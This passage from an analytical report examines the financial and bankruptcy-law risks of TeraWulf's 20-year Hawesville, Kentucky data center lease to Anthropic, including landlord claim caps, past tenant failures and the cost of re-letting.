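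### What objectors say

The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) approved the power contract on August 21. In its order, the commission called the customer protections "adequate" (Niemeyer, 2026, *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*). It also found that the terms don't give TeraWulf an unreasonable advantage over other customers, tED magazine reported.

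At a public meeting in July, residents raised concerns about electricity bills, air pollution, noise and water, according to WEKU's *KY utility regulator OKs electricity contract for TeraWulf’s Hancock County data center* (2026). Gary Elder, who worked at the smelter for 40 years, told Niemeyer that the data center "might not be a bad thing" because of the tax revenue, but added, "We haven't seen the bad yet."

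The worry about water looks the weakest. TeraWulf expects to draw 400,000 to 600,000 gallons from wells at the site to fill each building's cooling system once, about as much as the smelter used in a day. After that the liquid circulates in closed loops, with some extra water sprayed on the equipment for about 150 hours a year. Noise and air pollution are harder to judge because the commission approved the contract before TeraWulf had finished studying either. TeraWulf has to file both studies within 30 days of completing them.

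A lawyer from an environmental group raised a more difficult objection about regional transmission. TeraWulf pays for the equipment at its own site and for its share of the regional network. But if large new users like this one require new long-distance lines, customers across the region could have to share the cost. Demand from the campus could also raise wholesale prices for everyone who buys power in the same market. A contract with one customer can't prevent either effect. The Hawesville campus is a milder case than most new data centers because the smelter there used about as much power until 2022, but the region's grid may have less spare capacity now.

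Big Rivers said serving the campus would add nothing to its own costs because it passes them all on, and it didn't produce a separate study of those costs. Neither Big Rivers nor TeraWulf studied the project's wider economic impact, so the commission relied largely on the companies' own estimates of jobs and revenue when it considered the local benefits.

### The tax revenue at stake

TeraWulf expects the campus to bring more than $22 million in local taxes in its first full year, about a third of it from the school district's tax on electricity. The commission noted that this revenue was "not guaranteed". A six-month delay would postpone about $11 million. If the halls opened but the servers sat idle, the schools would lose most of the electricity tax. Property tax revenue would hold up better at first but would fall if assessors reduced the value of the buildings and servers. Local governments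 that borrow or hire staff expecting this money would take on a small part of the construction risk.

TeraWulf has promised to pay every tax that applies to the project, but it could keep that promise and still use an exemption. Its energy plan doesn't mention a local tax concession. According to WEKU, Kentucky's legislature approved tax incentives for data centers in 2025, and leading lawmakers now question whether the industry needs them, or needs them for as long.

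The largest amount at stake may be sales tax on the servers. At Kentucky's 6% rate, the tax on $10 billion of servers would be $600 million. TeraWulf expects the project to produce more than $1 billion in state and local taxes over 20 years, but its list of taxes omits sales tax on servers. TeraWulf may expect an exemption, or it may have left out taxes that Anthropic would pay. If Anthropic is counting on an exemption and the legislature ends it before the servers arrive, its first set of servers could cost 6% more. That decision would affect the state's revenue rather than Hancock County's.

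## What happens if the tenant defaults

Once the halls are open, TeraWulf will depend on Anthropic for about $61 million in rent a month. Anthropic might pay late, persuade TeraWulf to accept less, or file for bankruptcy. Only bankruptcy could free Anthropic from the lease without TeraWulf's agreement, unless the lease has an exit clause.

A tenant that pays late still owes the full rent, usually with interest. If Anthropic missed one month's rent, its landlord, the TeraWulf subsidiary Raylan, would be short by nearly twice its monthly bond interest. A modest cash reserve could cover the shortfall if Anthropic soon caught up.

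A renegotiation would lower the rent permanently. On the earlier estimates, a cut of about 13% in the first full year would use up everything Raylan has left after operating costs and debt payments. By the eleventh year, the rent will have risen enough that Raylan could absorb a cut of about 30% if its debt payments stayed the same. TeraWulf has less reason to agree to any cut while Google's support is in force, because an agreed cut isn't a default and Google probably wouldn't owe the difference.

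Anthropic's bargaining position would depend on how likely its landlord thought a bankruptcy was. If a tenant abandons a lease outside bankruptcy, the landlord can generally sue for the rent it loses over the rest of the term, minus what a new tenant pays. Bankruptcy law reduces that claim, so a landlord may prefer lowering the rent to going to court.

### Keeping, transferring or rejecting the lease

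A large American company in financial trouble usually files under chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets it keep operating while it works out a plan to pay its creditors. Section 365 of the code lets the company keep or reject each of its leases, subject to the court's approval.

If Anthropic kept the Hawesville lease in bankruptcy, it would have to pay the missed rent, compensate Raylan for its losses and give "adequate assurance" that it could pay in future. It could also keep the lease and then transfer it to another company, which would have to give the same assurance. Anthropic would not be liable for any breaches after the transfer. Its other option would be to reject the lease and hand back the buildings, which would give Raylan a claim for damages.

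In bankruptcy, Anthropic could transfer the lease even if the contract forbade it. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a law firm's guide to financing data centers, advises landlords to require their consent before a tenant transfers a lease to an unrelated company, and to base that consent on the company's credit rating or net worth. That requirement protects lenders only until the tenant files for bankruptcy. A judge then decides whether the new tenant is good enough, though the landlord can demand the kind of deposit it would have asked of a similar tenant at the start of the lease.

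These rules favor the tenant's creditors whether rents have risen or fallen. If the market rent for data centers had risen well above Anthropic's, another company might pay to take over the lease, and the money would go to Anthropic's creditors instead of TeraWulf. If the market rent had fallen, Anthropic could reject the lease and leave TeraWulf to find a tenant at the lower rent.

Anthropic would have 120 days to decide, and the court could add 90. Any further extension would need Raylan's written consent. Anthropic would have to keep paying rent during this time, although the court could postpone rent due in the first 60 days until day 60. At the first full year's rent of about $2 million a day, Raylan would collect roughly $420 million over the 210 days.

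When a tenant files for bankruptcy, the rent for the rest of that month, known as stub rent, may arrive later. Law360's *NJ Ruling Sheds Light on When Stub Rent Must Be Paid* describes one of the first written decisions on the timing, and names AI companies with data center leases among the tenants the decision could affect. If Anthropic filed the day after its rent fell due, the timing of nearly $61 million in rent could be at issue.

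A landlord can't end the lease solely because the tenant is bankrupt, even if the contract allows it. That could complicate Google's support. At Lake Mariner, Google has only 30 days to choose its response to a default, but a bankrupt tenant may have up to 210 days to decide whether to keep its lease. Google might have to wait for the tenant to reject the lease before it could take over the halls.

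### The cap on the landlord's claim

After a rejection, the U.S. Code's *Allowance of claims or interests*, section 502(b)(6), limits how much a landlord can claim from the bankrupt tenant. The landlord can claim all overdue rent, plus future rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term (up to three years), whichever is greater.

If the lease were rejected with all 20 years left, Raylan's claim for future rent would be limited to 15% of the remaining term, or three years. At the average rent of $950 million a year, the claim would be at most $2.85 billion of the $19 billion in remaining rent. With ten years left, the limit would be a year and a half of rent, or about $1.4 billion. Once fewer than six years and eight months remain, the one-year minimum applies.

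According to the notes to the statute, Congress limited these claims because a landlord's losses over many years were hard to prove and because the landlord gets its building back. Without a limit, a landlord with a long lease could take much of the money available to the tenant's other creditors and then rent the building to someone else.

Courts disagree about whether the 15% applies to the remaining time or the remaining rent. Under the time approach, the landlord claims the rent due in the first 15% of the remaining months. Under the rent approach, the landlord claims 15% of all the remaining rent. The two give the same amount if rent never changes, but a lease with rising rent has its most expensive years at the end, and only the rent approach counts them. The rent approach therefore usually favors landlords with long leases and rising rents, as Jones Day's *New York Bankruptcy Court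 Breaks From Precedent* (2023) explains.

The table applies both to Hawesville, with the rent rising 2.7% a year as estimated earlier. It excludes overdue rent.

| Years left | Rent still due | Cap at the average rent | Cap by time, rising rent | Cap by rent, rising rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $19.0 billion | $2.85 billion | $2.25 billion | $2.25 billion |
| 15 | $15.2 billion | $2.14 billion | $1.91 billion | $2.27 billion |
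| 10 | $10.8 billion | $1.43 billion | $1.44 billion | $1.61 billion |
| 5 | $5.7 billion | $0.95 billion | $1.09 billion | $1.09 billion |

The dispute makes no difference at the start of the lease, because the ceiling of three years' rent applies under either approach. Mondaq's *Landlords Beware* interprets that ceiling as rent for the next three years, which at Hawesville would be the three with the lowest rent. With 15 years left, the two approaches differ by about $360 million.

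Most courts now measure the 15% by time rather than rent. In the case of the retailer Filene's Basement, a Delaware judge reasoned that the statute compares the 15% with one year, so both must be periods of time (Bayard, 2016). Courts in Illinois, Michigan and New York had used rent. New York's bankruptcy judges had done so since at least 1993, until one of them switched to time in *Cortlandt Liquidating LLC* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023). The landlord, which had claimed $44.4 million, lost on every issue on appeal in March 2024, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation and could file there, so the time approach is the safer assumption.

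The cap may cover more than basic rent. Courts have included property tax, insurance and maintenance charges that a tenant pays under its lease, according to Mintz (2025). If Anthropic reimburses TeraWulf for electricity, three years of those payments would add about $700 million to the cap. But Raylan would also have to show a loss, and TeraWulf wouldn't be buying electricity for empty halls. Raylan would have a better argument for claiming the power contract's minimum charges, which are more than $26 million a year.

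The cap reduces a landlord's claim only when the loss exceeds it. Suppose Anthropic rejected the lease with ten years left and a new tenant immediately agreed to pay 90% of the old rent. Raylan would lose about $1.1 billion over the ten years and could claim all of it. If the new tenant paid only 50%, the loss would be $5.4 billion, and Raylan could claim little more than a quarter of it.

A landlord rarely collects even the capped claim in full. Proskauer's *Navigating a Tenant's Bankruptcy* notes that a landlord without a deposit or other security is paid after secured lenders, the costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts, and often gets nothing. At an illustrative recovery of 30 cents on the dollar, a $2.25 billion claim would bring in $675 million, about 13% of the $5.25 billion TeraWulf plans to borrow.

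The cap may apply even when the tenant can afford to pay in full. Jones Day's *Statutory Cap on Lease Rejection Damage Claims in Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that in November 2025 a Missouri court applied it to the landlord of the genetic testing company 23andMe, even though 23andMe's plan might also leave money for its shareholders. In theory, a healthy company could therefore use bankruptcy to escape a 20-year lease for about three years' rent. Anthropic would be very unlikely to do that over Hawesville alone. Courts can dismiss a case not filed in good faith, and filing would put Anthropic's other contracts, credit and customer relationships at risk to escape about 2% of its commitments.

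### Whether a data center agreement is a lease of real property

The cap applies only to a "lease of real property", meaning land and buildings. Many companies that use data centers instead sign a license, which lets them keep equipment in a building but gives them no property right in it. Logix's *Product Supplement* (2019), a contract for renting space in a shared data center, states that it grants a license and not an interest in property. Quarles' *The Devil Is In The Data Center Occupancy Agreement* explains that a customer with a license can also lose its space if a lender forecloses on the building.

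The Kentucky agreement is probably a real lease, because Anthropic gets three whole buildings for 20 years and will fill them with its own servers. Raylan could still argue that part of the payment is for running the power and cooling systems, and that the cap shouldn't reduce that part. The argument would be stronger if the contract priced those services separately.

Raylan would also escape the cap if a court decided that the lease was really a loan. The notes to the statute exclude financing leases, in which the tenant takes on most of the risks of ownership or can buy the building at the end for almost nothing. Accounts of the Kentucky deal mention no such purchase option, and TeraWulf expects to own the campus after Anthropic leaves. Some other AI leases more closely resemble loans. Meta backs the investors who financed its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and that backing can include a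 guarantee of the building's future value, according to Clifford Chance's description of such deals. Such a guarantee moves a risk that landlords normally bear onto the tenant.

The cap on landlords' claims could cost them a lot if Anthropic failed, because it would not limit the claims of cloud companies, whose contracts are for services. Suppose a landlord and a cloud company each lost $10 billion, the cap limited the landlord's claim to $1.5 billion, and Anthropic had $4.6 billion to divide between them. Each would get 40 cents per dollar of its allowed claim. The cloud company would recover $4 billion, while the landlord would recover $600 million, or 6% of its loss.

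### Why Google's promise matters more after a bankruptcy

A solvent guarantor generally can't use the tenant's cap. Section 502 limits claims against the bankrupt company, and under another part of the Bankruptcy Code, wiping out that company's debt doesn't release anyone else who is liable for it. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ruled, in Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy case, that a bankruptcy plan can't release outsiders from claims without the consent of the people who hold them. If Google owed Raylan $5.25 billion under its support agreement, Anthropic's bankruptcy wouldn't reduce that to $2.25 billion.

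Google might still owe less than the full rent if its own contract sets a lower maximum or lets it pay to terminate the lease. But TeraWulf and its lenders would be able to read those terms before they built or lent.

The law is less settled when the guarantor is also bankrupt. The New York court that heard the Cortlandt appeal applied the cap to a bankrupt guarantor, according to Jones Day's *New York District Court* (2024). Jones Day also lists cases from Texas and Georgia in which courts refused to do so. Google's credit makes this unlikely to matter at Hawesville, but it could matter where a weaker company guarantees the rent.

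The cap does limit what Google could get back from Anthropic. A guarantor's claim for reimbursement can't exceed the claim the court would have allowed the landlord. If Google paid $5.25 billion with 20 years left on the lease, it could claim at most about $2.25 billion, plus any overdue rent it had covered. If creditors were paid 30 cents on the dollar, Google would recover about $675 million and lose nearly $4.6 billion, before counting any value in the equity it received in Raylan.

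Clifford Chance argues that a landlord should get the guarantee when it signs the lease, and it classes projects as high-yield if their support starts only when rent does. Google's support at Hawesville starts even later, when the last hall in each building opens, and ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months. If Anthropic earned that rating but later went bankrupt and rejected the lease in mid-2033, about $15.2 billion of rent would remain. Raylan's claim for future rent would be about $1.9 billion to $2.3 billion, and it would collect less than $700 million if the claim paid 30 cents on the dollar. Its lenders would have to recover the rest of their money, perhaps $4 billion or more, from the campus.

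TeraWulf could ask for other protection when Google's support ends, such as a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the landlord if the tenant defaults. Landlords like these because they can usually collect from the bank without the bankruptcy court's permission. *Letters of Credit in Tenant Bankruptcy* (Onder and Lemkin, 2026) warns that recent cases have made them less dependable than landlords assume. A bank would also charge Anthropic for the promise, and probably wouldn't cover more than a small part of a 20-year lease.

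### Celsius and Core Scientific, 2022

No AI company has rejected a lease as large as Hawesville's, so the closest precedents come from other businesses. Core Scientific was one of the largest bitcoin miners, and it also housed and powered machines for customers. One customer was Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that filed for bankruptcy in July 2022.

Celsius kept its machines running at Core's sites but refused to pay extra charges for electricity, which it argued the contract didn't allow. In October Core said Celsius owed it about $5.4 million. Celsius argued that bankruptcy law barred Core from switching the machines off, so Core kept paying for the power.

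Core itself filed for bankruptcy in December. Low bitcoin prices and its own heavy debts did more harm than Celsius's unpaid bills, but Core had little cash left to cover the missing payments. In January 2023 the court let Core shut down more than 37,000 of Celsius's machines and free the space for other customers. The companies settled later that year. Celsius paid Core $14 million in cash, but the payment also bought a mining site in Texas, so it doesn't show how much of the unpaid bill Core recovered.

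The dispute over electricity is the most relevant to Hawesville. If Anthropic went bankrupt and disputed what it had to reimburse, TeraWulf would have to keep paying the cooperatives or risk losing the campus's power. Section 365 gives landlords some help. Until a tenant that has defaulted decides whether to keep the lease, it can't demand services without paying for them under the lease's terms, though this rule wouldn't settle a disagreement about what those terms mean.

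Anthropic is better protected than Celsius was because it has a lease. Celsius had a hosting agreement, so it lost its space when Core ended the contract. If a landlord goes bankrupt and rejects a lease of real property, the tenant can generally stay for the rest of its term as long as it keeps paying rent.

### WeWork, 2023

WeWork took long leases on office buildings and rented out the space to customers who could often leave within months. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2023 and immediately asked the court to let it reject nearly 70 leases, mostly for offices it no longer used. It then used the threat of further rejections to bargain with its other landlords. By April 2024, WeWork estimated that it had cut its future rent by more than $8 billion, or over 40%.

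WeWork landlords that agreed to new terms kept a tenant but gave up part of their rent. Those whose leases WeWork rejected got their buildings back, along with capped claims that were worth little. WeWork's secured lenders had to be repaid before these landlords, and even the lenders didn't get all their money back in cash. The lenders and a new investor, the property software company Yardi, took nearly all of the reorganized company when it left bankruptcy in June 2024. Some landlords had deposits, letters of credit or limited guarantees, but these usually covered a small part of the remaining rent.

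Anthropic has a similar mismatch between its income and its rent, because many of its customers can leave quickly. Like WeWork, it also has enough leases that it could keep the cheapest and most useful ones and reject the rest in bankruptcy.

Anthropic would find it harder to leave Hawesville than WeWork did to leave an office, because it would have to remove roughly $10 billion of servers and find another building with enough power for them. It would probably want to keep the lease as long as the servers bring in more than the cost of rent and electricity. TeraWulf is most at risk when the servers are old and Anthropic has to decide whether to replace them.

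### Exodus, 2001

Exodus Communications is the closest precedent in the same industry. It leased buildings, fitted them out as data centers and housed websites for internet companies. It expanded quickly in the late 1990s, mostly with borrowed money. Many of its customers failed when the dot-com boom ended, and Exodus filed for bankruptcy in September 2001.

The British telecommunications company Cable & Wireless agreed that November to buy most of the business for about $850 million, including debts it took over. Landlords at the data centers it kept were entitled to their overdue rent and got a stronger tenant. Landlords at the other sites got their buildings back and had capped claims on what remained of Exodus. It is harder to establish how much they finally recovered on those claims.

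The rescue ended in December 2003, when the American business of Cable & Wireless filed for bankruptcy. Savvis, another data center company, bought it a few months later for $155 million. Some landlords faced a second bankrupt tenant little more than two years after the first. They could no longer claim against Exodus for the new tenant's missed rent, because a transfer in bankruptcy ends the old tenant's liability. They were protected only if they had obtained a deposit, or a guarantee from the British parent.

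Like AI companies, Exodus spent heavily on data centers before it could be sure of demand. Its customers were mostly small and its sites were spread across many cities, so a buyer could take the good sites and leave the rest. TeraWulf's lenders will have one campus with one tenant. If Anthropic failed, a buyer of its business could keep the Hawesville lease and pay the overdue rent, or reject the lease and leave Raylan with all three buildings empty.

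## What the building is worth without its tenant

If Anthropic gave up the Hawesville campus, it would take its servers and leave TeraWulf with three buildings, their cooling and power equipment, and a large grid connection. Two of TeraWulf's 2026 deals suggest lower and upper limits for what these would be worth. In February it bought the site for about $302 million, when it had no data center but did have what TeraWulf describes as a working substation and more than 250 acres to build on. In July it agreed to sell its 50.1% stake in the Abernathy campus in Texas, which already had a tenant and was due to open later in the year, for about $530 million, Data Center Frontier reported. Including the campus's $1.3 billion of debt, that price values all of Abernathy at about $2.4 billion, or $14 million per MW of critical IT load.

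At the Abernathy price, Hawesville would be worth about $5.6 billion with Anthropic as its tenant. The estimate may be somewhat high, because Abernathy may still have held unspent cash. A finished but empty campus would be worth between $0.3 billion and $5.6 billion. TeraWulf plans to borrow $5.25 billion, so its lenders would be fully covered only near the top of that range.

### What wears out and what lasts

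Servers lose their value fastest. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, reports that the cloud company CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years. Its competitor Nebius used four years until January 2026 and now uses five. Market prices can fall faster than these schedules suggest. The short-term rental price of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, fell about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, though it may not have kept falling at that rate after the shortage of 2026 began. At Hawesville, the loss would fall on Anthropic or the companies that lease it chips. TeraWulf's lenders wouldn't share the loss because they wouldn't have a claim on the servers.

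The cooling and electrical equipment inside the buildings ages more slowly. As a rule of thumb, backup batteries last 10 to 15 years, pumps and chillers 15 to 25, and transformers 30 or more. Over a 20-year lease, TeraWulf should expect to replace the batteries at least once and perhaps much of the cooling equipment. At Lake Mariner, it has worked with Schneider Electric and the cooling company Motivair on more than $290 million of such equipment, about 7% of the campus's $3.9 billion cost. Replacing equipment on that scale would be expensive but manageable.

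The land, the outer structure of the buildings and the grid connection last longest. The smelter's old power lines will serve the data center at Hawesville, and Lake Mariner's connection has already served a coal plant, a bitcoin mine and AI tenants. In the first quarter of 2026, TeraWulf recorded $11.9 million of extra depreciation on mining assets at Lake Mariner because it was retiring them early, but it could keep using the connection.

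The long-lived land and grid connection are a small share of what TeraWulf is borrowing against. The $302 million it paid for the site is about 6% of the planned $5.25 billion in bonds. Even if the land and grid connection were worth five times that price by the time Anthropic left, they would repay less than 30% of the bonds, so the bondholders also need the halls to suit another tenant.

### When new servers no longer fit the halls

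A hall can become outdated while its equipment still works, because each generation of servers tends to draw more power per rack. Hawesville's 401 MW would supply about 8,000 racks at 50 kilowatts each, but only about 800 at the 500 kilowatts that Nvidia's planned power system allows.

The campus would draw the same total power and give off the same heat in both cases, so TeraWulf could keep the substation and probably most of the outdoor cooling equipment. But each rack would use ten times as much power and give off ten times as much heat in the same space. That could require higher-voltage wiring, larger pipes, stronger floors, and liquid cooling that reaches the chips.

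Data center designs are already changing faster than TeraWulf can build. Its technology chief, Nazar Khan, told investors in August that the company had revised Lake Mariner's electrical and cooling requirements with Fluidstack after construction started, so that the halls would suit the latest hardware (AllMind). Hawesville's halls will probably need substantial work at least once before the lease ends in the late 2040s.

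Accounts of the Hawesville lease don't give its terms on refits. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf agreed in July to contribute about $150 million toward Fluidstack's costs of fitting out the halls, in return for more than $300 million of extra rent over ten years. If Fluidstack pays the extra rent evenly, TeraWulf earns about 15% a year on its contribution. Fluidstack also installs its own coolant distribution equipment. If Anthropic has similar terms, it will pay for most of the refits while it stays, directly or through higher rent.

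Anthropic might also owe rent on halls it couldn't use during the work. At the average rent, closing one building for six months would cost about $160 million. Anthropic could put off the expense by buying servers that fit the old halls, as long as manufacturers still made them.

Late in the lease, neither company may want to pay for improvements to the campus. With five years left, Anthropic would have little reason to fund improvements that last 15 years, and TeraWulf might not fund them either unless Anthropic promised to stay. The campus could therefore be at its most outdated just when TeraWulf needs to attract another tenant.

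### What a new tenant would have to pay

Re-letting, or finding a new tenant after the first has left, costs the landlord money. The landlord collects no rent while the building is empty, may have to pay for a refit, and may get less rent from the new tenant.

The $3.5 billion loan from the July plan is the simplest case. Repaying it over 20 years costs about $350 million a year, and running the campus costs about $140 million. To cover both, a new tenant would have to pay $490 million a year, or $102 per kilowatt per month. That is about 52% of Anthropic's average rent of $197. If a new tenant moved in as soon as Anthropic left, TeraWulf could cut the rent by nearly half and still pay its lenders.

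The buildings would more likely stand empty for a while. TeraWulf announced the Anthropic lease about five months after buying the site, when computing was very scarce. After signing, a new tenant would have to install and test its servers. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's August schedule allowed about six weeks between powering up a new hall's equipment and the start of rent, and a refit would take longer. A year without rent is therefore a reasonable assumption, and it could easily be more in a weak market.

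Suppose Anthropic leaves after ten years, and TeraWulf borrows at 7.75% to cover the empty period and any refit, then repays everything by the original 20-year date. The table shows the rent TeraWulf would then need from a new tenant, as a share of Anthropic's $950 million average. Anthropic's rent would be close to that average by then, if it rises as estimated earlier. The refit costs are illustrative. A $1 billion refit would cost about $2.5 million per MW, or a fifth to a quarter of TeraWulf's estimated construction cost.

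| What happens after Anthropic leaves | Rent needed with a $3.5 billion loan | Rent needed with a $5.25 billion loan |
|---|---|---|
| New tenant starts at once | 52% | 70% |
| One empty year | 60% | 81% |
| One empty year and a $500 million refit | 68% | 89% |
| One empty year and a $1 billion refit | 76% | 98% |
| Two empty years | 70% | 95% |
| Two empty years and a $1 billion refit | 88% | 113% |

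With the smaller loan, an empty year would leave TeraWulf $490 million short. Repaying that over the next nine years would add about $78 million a year, raising the rent it needs from 52% to 60% of the average. This assumes that an empty campus costs as much to run as a full one. TeraWulf could cut staff, but it would have to pay the power contract's minimum charges, which Anthropic probably covers while it is the tenant.

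With the larger loan, TeraWulf could offer a new tenant little discount. After one empty year and a $1 billion refit, it would need almost the full average rent, and after a second empty year it would need more than Anthropic was paying.

TeraWulf could let the three buildings separately, which would make it easier to find tenants, but it would miss out on rent if one stayed empty. If it let only two and running costs stayed the same, their tenants would have to pay 77% of the original rent per MW with the smaller loan and 105% with the larger one.

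The calculation also assumes that someone would lend to TeraWulf at 7.75% while the campus was empty. Even after a new tenant moved in, borrowing could be more expensive if that tenant had weak credit. Feeley cites CoreWeave, which paid 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate for an investment-grade loan in March 2026, and 5.5 points above it in August for a loan that relied on unrated and riskier customers. After ten years, TeraWulf would still owe about $2.4 billion on the smaller loan. If its rate rose by 3.25 points, the difference between CoreWeave's two loans, TeraWulf would pay about $77 million more in the first year, or another 8% of Anthropic's average rent.

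### The October 2026 argument about stranded sites

A stranded asset is one that can no longer earn back what its owner spent on it. In late October 2026, Elon Musk warned on X of "a lot of stranded compute in partially complete data centers". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya endorsed the warning on October 25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns neoclouds are undercapitalized as stranded compute risk grows* (2026). Neoclouds are young companies, such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, that rent out AI chips. Palihapitiya called them disorganized and poorly capitalized, though he thought some were better than others.

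Musk replied that lenders had almost stopped funding companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers, and predicted that many neoclouds would fail or merge. Feeley, a commentator on AI finance, agreed the same day. He thinks these companies will fail when their loans come due, because the chips pledged as collateral lose value faster than the companies can repay the debt. He expects a surplus of chips but a continuing shortage of powered sites.

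Musk and Palihapitiya both have a stake in the argument. Musk's company SpaceX sells computing to Anthropic and had just borrowed $40 billion for chips, so it competes with neoclouds for customers and loans. Palihapitiya owns land with power connections, which becomes more valuable if buyers believe power is the scarce resource.

Their warnings were about neoclouds and half-built data centers in general, but former bitcoin miners were an obvious target because they borrow heavily to build such sites, often for neoclouds. TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, responded that weekend, writing that TeraWulf doesn't start building until it has power, financing, a fixed-price construction contract, and a long-term tenant whose rent an investment-grade company backs, according to Moadel (2026), in *TeraWulf Jumps 7% as CEO Pushes Back on Stranded Data Center Fears*. "We may move dirt early, but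 we don't build on spec," Prager wrote, meaning that TeraWulf doesn't put up a building before finding a tenant for it. He added that what others call stranded assets, "we may call a development pipeline".

TeraWulf's shares rose 7% on the Monday after Prager's reply, but his reply may not have been the only reason. The company had also just enlarged its revolving credit facility, and AI infrastructure stocks were recovering from a steep fall. On Tuesday TeraWulf gained another 5%, while its competitors Cipher Digital and IREN gained 8% and 7%, as Moadel (2026) reported in *AI Infrastructure Stocks Rise as Rebound From Steep Selloff Extends*.

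Prager is right on the most important point, that TeraWulf had a tenant for Hawesville before it put up the building. Anthropic signed the lease in July, and contractors were still putting in the pilings in November. TeraWulf also spends little on developing sites that have no tenant. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent about $6 million, excluding what it paid to buy the sites.

The rest of what Prager described hadn't happened yet when he wrote. Google signed its support agreements for Hawesville ten days after his post. In early November, TeraWulf and Fluor still hadn't agreed on a maximum construction price, and in early December TeraWulf still hadn't sold the bonds.

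His reply addresses the worry that a site will never find a tenant, but not the danger of losing one later. If Anthropic left in 2038, TeraWulf would own an empty data center, just as if it had built one without a tenant lined up. It would have collected ten years of rent and repaid some of its debt by then, but the building would be ten years old.

A long-lived asset can still lose most of its market value. Feeley's example is Global Crossing, a telecommunications company that said it had spent more than $15 billion on its fiber network. After its bankruptcy, a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the company in December 2003 for $250 million, which valued all the shares at about $400 million. The cables carried traffic for years afterwards, but most of the benefit went to the new owners.

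### Would another company want Hawesville?

Hawesville would attract a second tenant mainly because its power is already connected. Feeley estimates that a buyer without power is about five years from earning revenue, based on the typical 61-month wait for a grid connection among American power projects completed in 2025. Those projects were power stations, so their wait is only a loose guide to a data center's.

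TeraWulf's Muskie campus in eastern Kentucky is a closer comparison. The company bought that site in May 2026 and expects its first power in the last quarter of 2028, about two and a half years later. A new tenant at Hawesville could avoid most of a similar wait. TeraWulf holds the Hawesville power contract itself, so it would keep the connection when Anthropic left, as long as it kept paying the minimum charges.

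In late 2026, tenants were demanding more than $5 million for each day a data center was late, up from about $1 million earlier in the year, according to a report from The Information that 24/7 Wall St. relayed. That suggests space was scarce, but a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of demand in 2038. Muskie already has an agreement for 1,000 MW, and TeraWulf hopes to double that. A decade from now, Hawesville could be competing with newer and larger campuses, including its owner's.

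The location limits who might replace Anthropic as the tenant. Hawesville is a small town, and Data Center Frontier notes that TeraWulf doesn't present city fiber routes or ordinary business customers as its main advantage. A bank that wants a few racks near its offices would look elsewhere. Distance matters much less for training AI models, so the likely tenants are other AI developers, the largest cloud companies and neoclouds.

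Palihapitiya's complaints apply to much of that short list. He says neoclouds are poorly funded and that the largest cloud companies can take three months just to sign a confidentiality agreement. Three months with an empty campus would cost TeraWulf more than $120 million, even with the smaller loan.

TeraWulf is also building the halls to Anthropic's specifications. This may not make them much harder to lease to another company, because Anthropic uses four families of chips and hadn't announced which ones it would install at Hawesville. If it asked for halls that could take several kinds, another company could probably use them with modest changes. Halls built around one kind of chip would be harder to lease.

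In a market like late 2026's, TeraWulf could probably find a new tenant quickly and might get a higher rent. The power connection makes Hawesville easier to re-let than most buildings in a small town, but the new rent might not be high enough to support $5.25 billion of debt.

### If Anthropic pays for 20 years and then leaves

A tenant can also leave without defaulting, by not renewing. 金融界 reported that Bernstein analysts were fairly confident AI companies would honor their existing computing contracts but doubted that some independent computing suppliers would win renewals. Their research was mainly about OpenAI, not the Kentucky lease. A supplier that rents out its own chips faces more risk at renewal than a landlord, because by then the chips are old and the customer can get better ones elsewhere.

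TeraWulf is more exposed to this risk at Lake Mariner than in Kentucky. Its leases there with Fluidstack, a neocloud, run for only ten years, and about $2.27 billion of debt on the campus falls due in 2030. Anyone who refinances that debt will have only six or seven years of contracted rent left and will have to judge whether Fluidstack will stay.

The first 20 years of the Hawesville lease end in 2047 or 2048. If TeraWulf repaid its debt on a 20-year schedule, it would owe little or nothing by then, and renewal would matter mainly to its shareholders. If Anthropic didn't renew, they could lose up to $14 billion of rent from the two extensions, minus whatever a new tenant paid.

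The extension options favor Anthropic. TeraWulf's $33 billion total suggests that the lease already sets the rent for the extension years. If market rents are higher in the late 2040s, Anthropic can stay at the agreed price. If they are lower, it can leave or threaten to leave to get a lower rent. TeraWulf may be able to tell early whether Anthropic will stay by watching whether it buys a full new set of servers in the last few years of the lease.

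## Whether slower AI growth would cause losses

On the day Anthropic signed the Hawesville lease, Constellation Research pointed out in *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf* (2026) that the deal assumes Anthropic "will be around and much larger in 20 years". The same month, Nová warned more broadly in *Anthropic si pronajal datacentrum na 20 let*, published in the Czech magazine Computertrends, that projects like this one will have a problem if AI development slows. She cited unnamed analysts who thought a slowdown or a loss of investor interest could put some multibillion-dollar projects under heavy financial pressure.

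Neither article explains how slower growth would cause a loss. Anthropic owes the same rent whether AI improves quickly or slowly, and the average annual rent is only about 1.2% of its annual revenue at the October 2026 pace.

The warning would come true at Hawesville only if several other things also went wrong. Anthropic's revenue would have to fall short of its total payment commitments, or computing would have to become so cheap that Anthropic no longer needed all its data halls. Anthropic would also have to run out of other spending to cut. If it then stopped paying, other potential tenants would have to be in trouble too, since otherwise TeraWulf could lease the campus to one of them.

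### Will Anthropic's revenue keep up?

Anthropic's revenue was still rising quickly in the autumn. Its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about a fifth above the third-quarter pace.

Much of the growth comes from existing customers. Rijo reported that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, so customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had paid more than $10 million. Anthropic therefore depends less on any one customer than TeraWulf does. But customers who increased their spending ninefold in a year without a long contract could reduce it quickly.

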